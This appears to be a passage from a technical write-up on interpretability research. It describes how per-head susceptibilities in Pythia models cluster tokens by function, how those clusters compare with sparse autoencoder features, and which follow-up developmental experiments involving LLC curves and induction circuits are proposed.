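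In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied this to Pythia-14M. They computed the susceptibility of every attention head to each of 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. This gives each token a list of numbers, one per head. A clustering algorithm found 510 groups of tokens with similar lists, which should be tokens that the model predicts in similar ways.

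The clusters depend on a token's function as well as its identity. An asterisk falls into one set of clusters when it means multiplication and into another when it marks italics, while the letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, a method that doesn't use this sampler. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal vectors into many components that are each rarely active. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature, although the features came from Pythia-70M. They warn against reading much into the exact rate, because each token belongs to at most one cluster but can activate several features.

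Tokens that cluster together in the 14M model also group together in larger models, up to 1.4B parameters, while random sets of tokens don't. Rerunning the clustering on the larger models finds fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. Gordon and colleagues suggest this may be because sampling gets harder with more parameters, distances get noisier, or larger models respond to more patterns at once. The draws come from preconditioned SGLD, so it would be worth checking how far they move the weights. Still, the clusters show that such draws can retain detailed information about how a model uses its tokens, which a whole-model LLC estimate averages away.

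These results describe trained models, so they don't yet give a developmental curve for Pythia. In theory, a component's response to a pattern should be near zero before the model learns the pattern and grow as the relevant structure forms. Measuring the 26 bracket components' susceptibility to closing brackets at each checkpoint would test this against a known circuit. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies susceptibilities to reward models, so it doesn't include this test.

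Researchers can also use susceptibilities to design training experiments. In a language model with 3 million parameters, Wang and Murfet used them to find the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit. The circuit formed earlier when those tokens had more weight in training, and later or not at all when they had less. Retraining a small Pythia model with its tokens reweighted in the same way and its original learning-rate schedule would show whether a bend in its LLC curve moves with the circuit or stays at the end of the warm-up.
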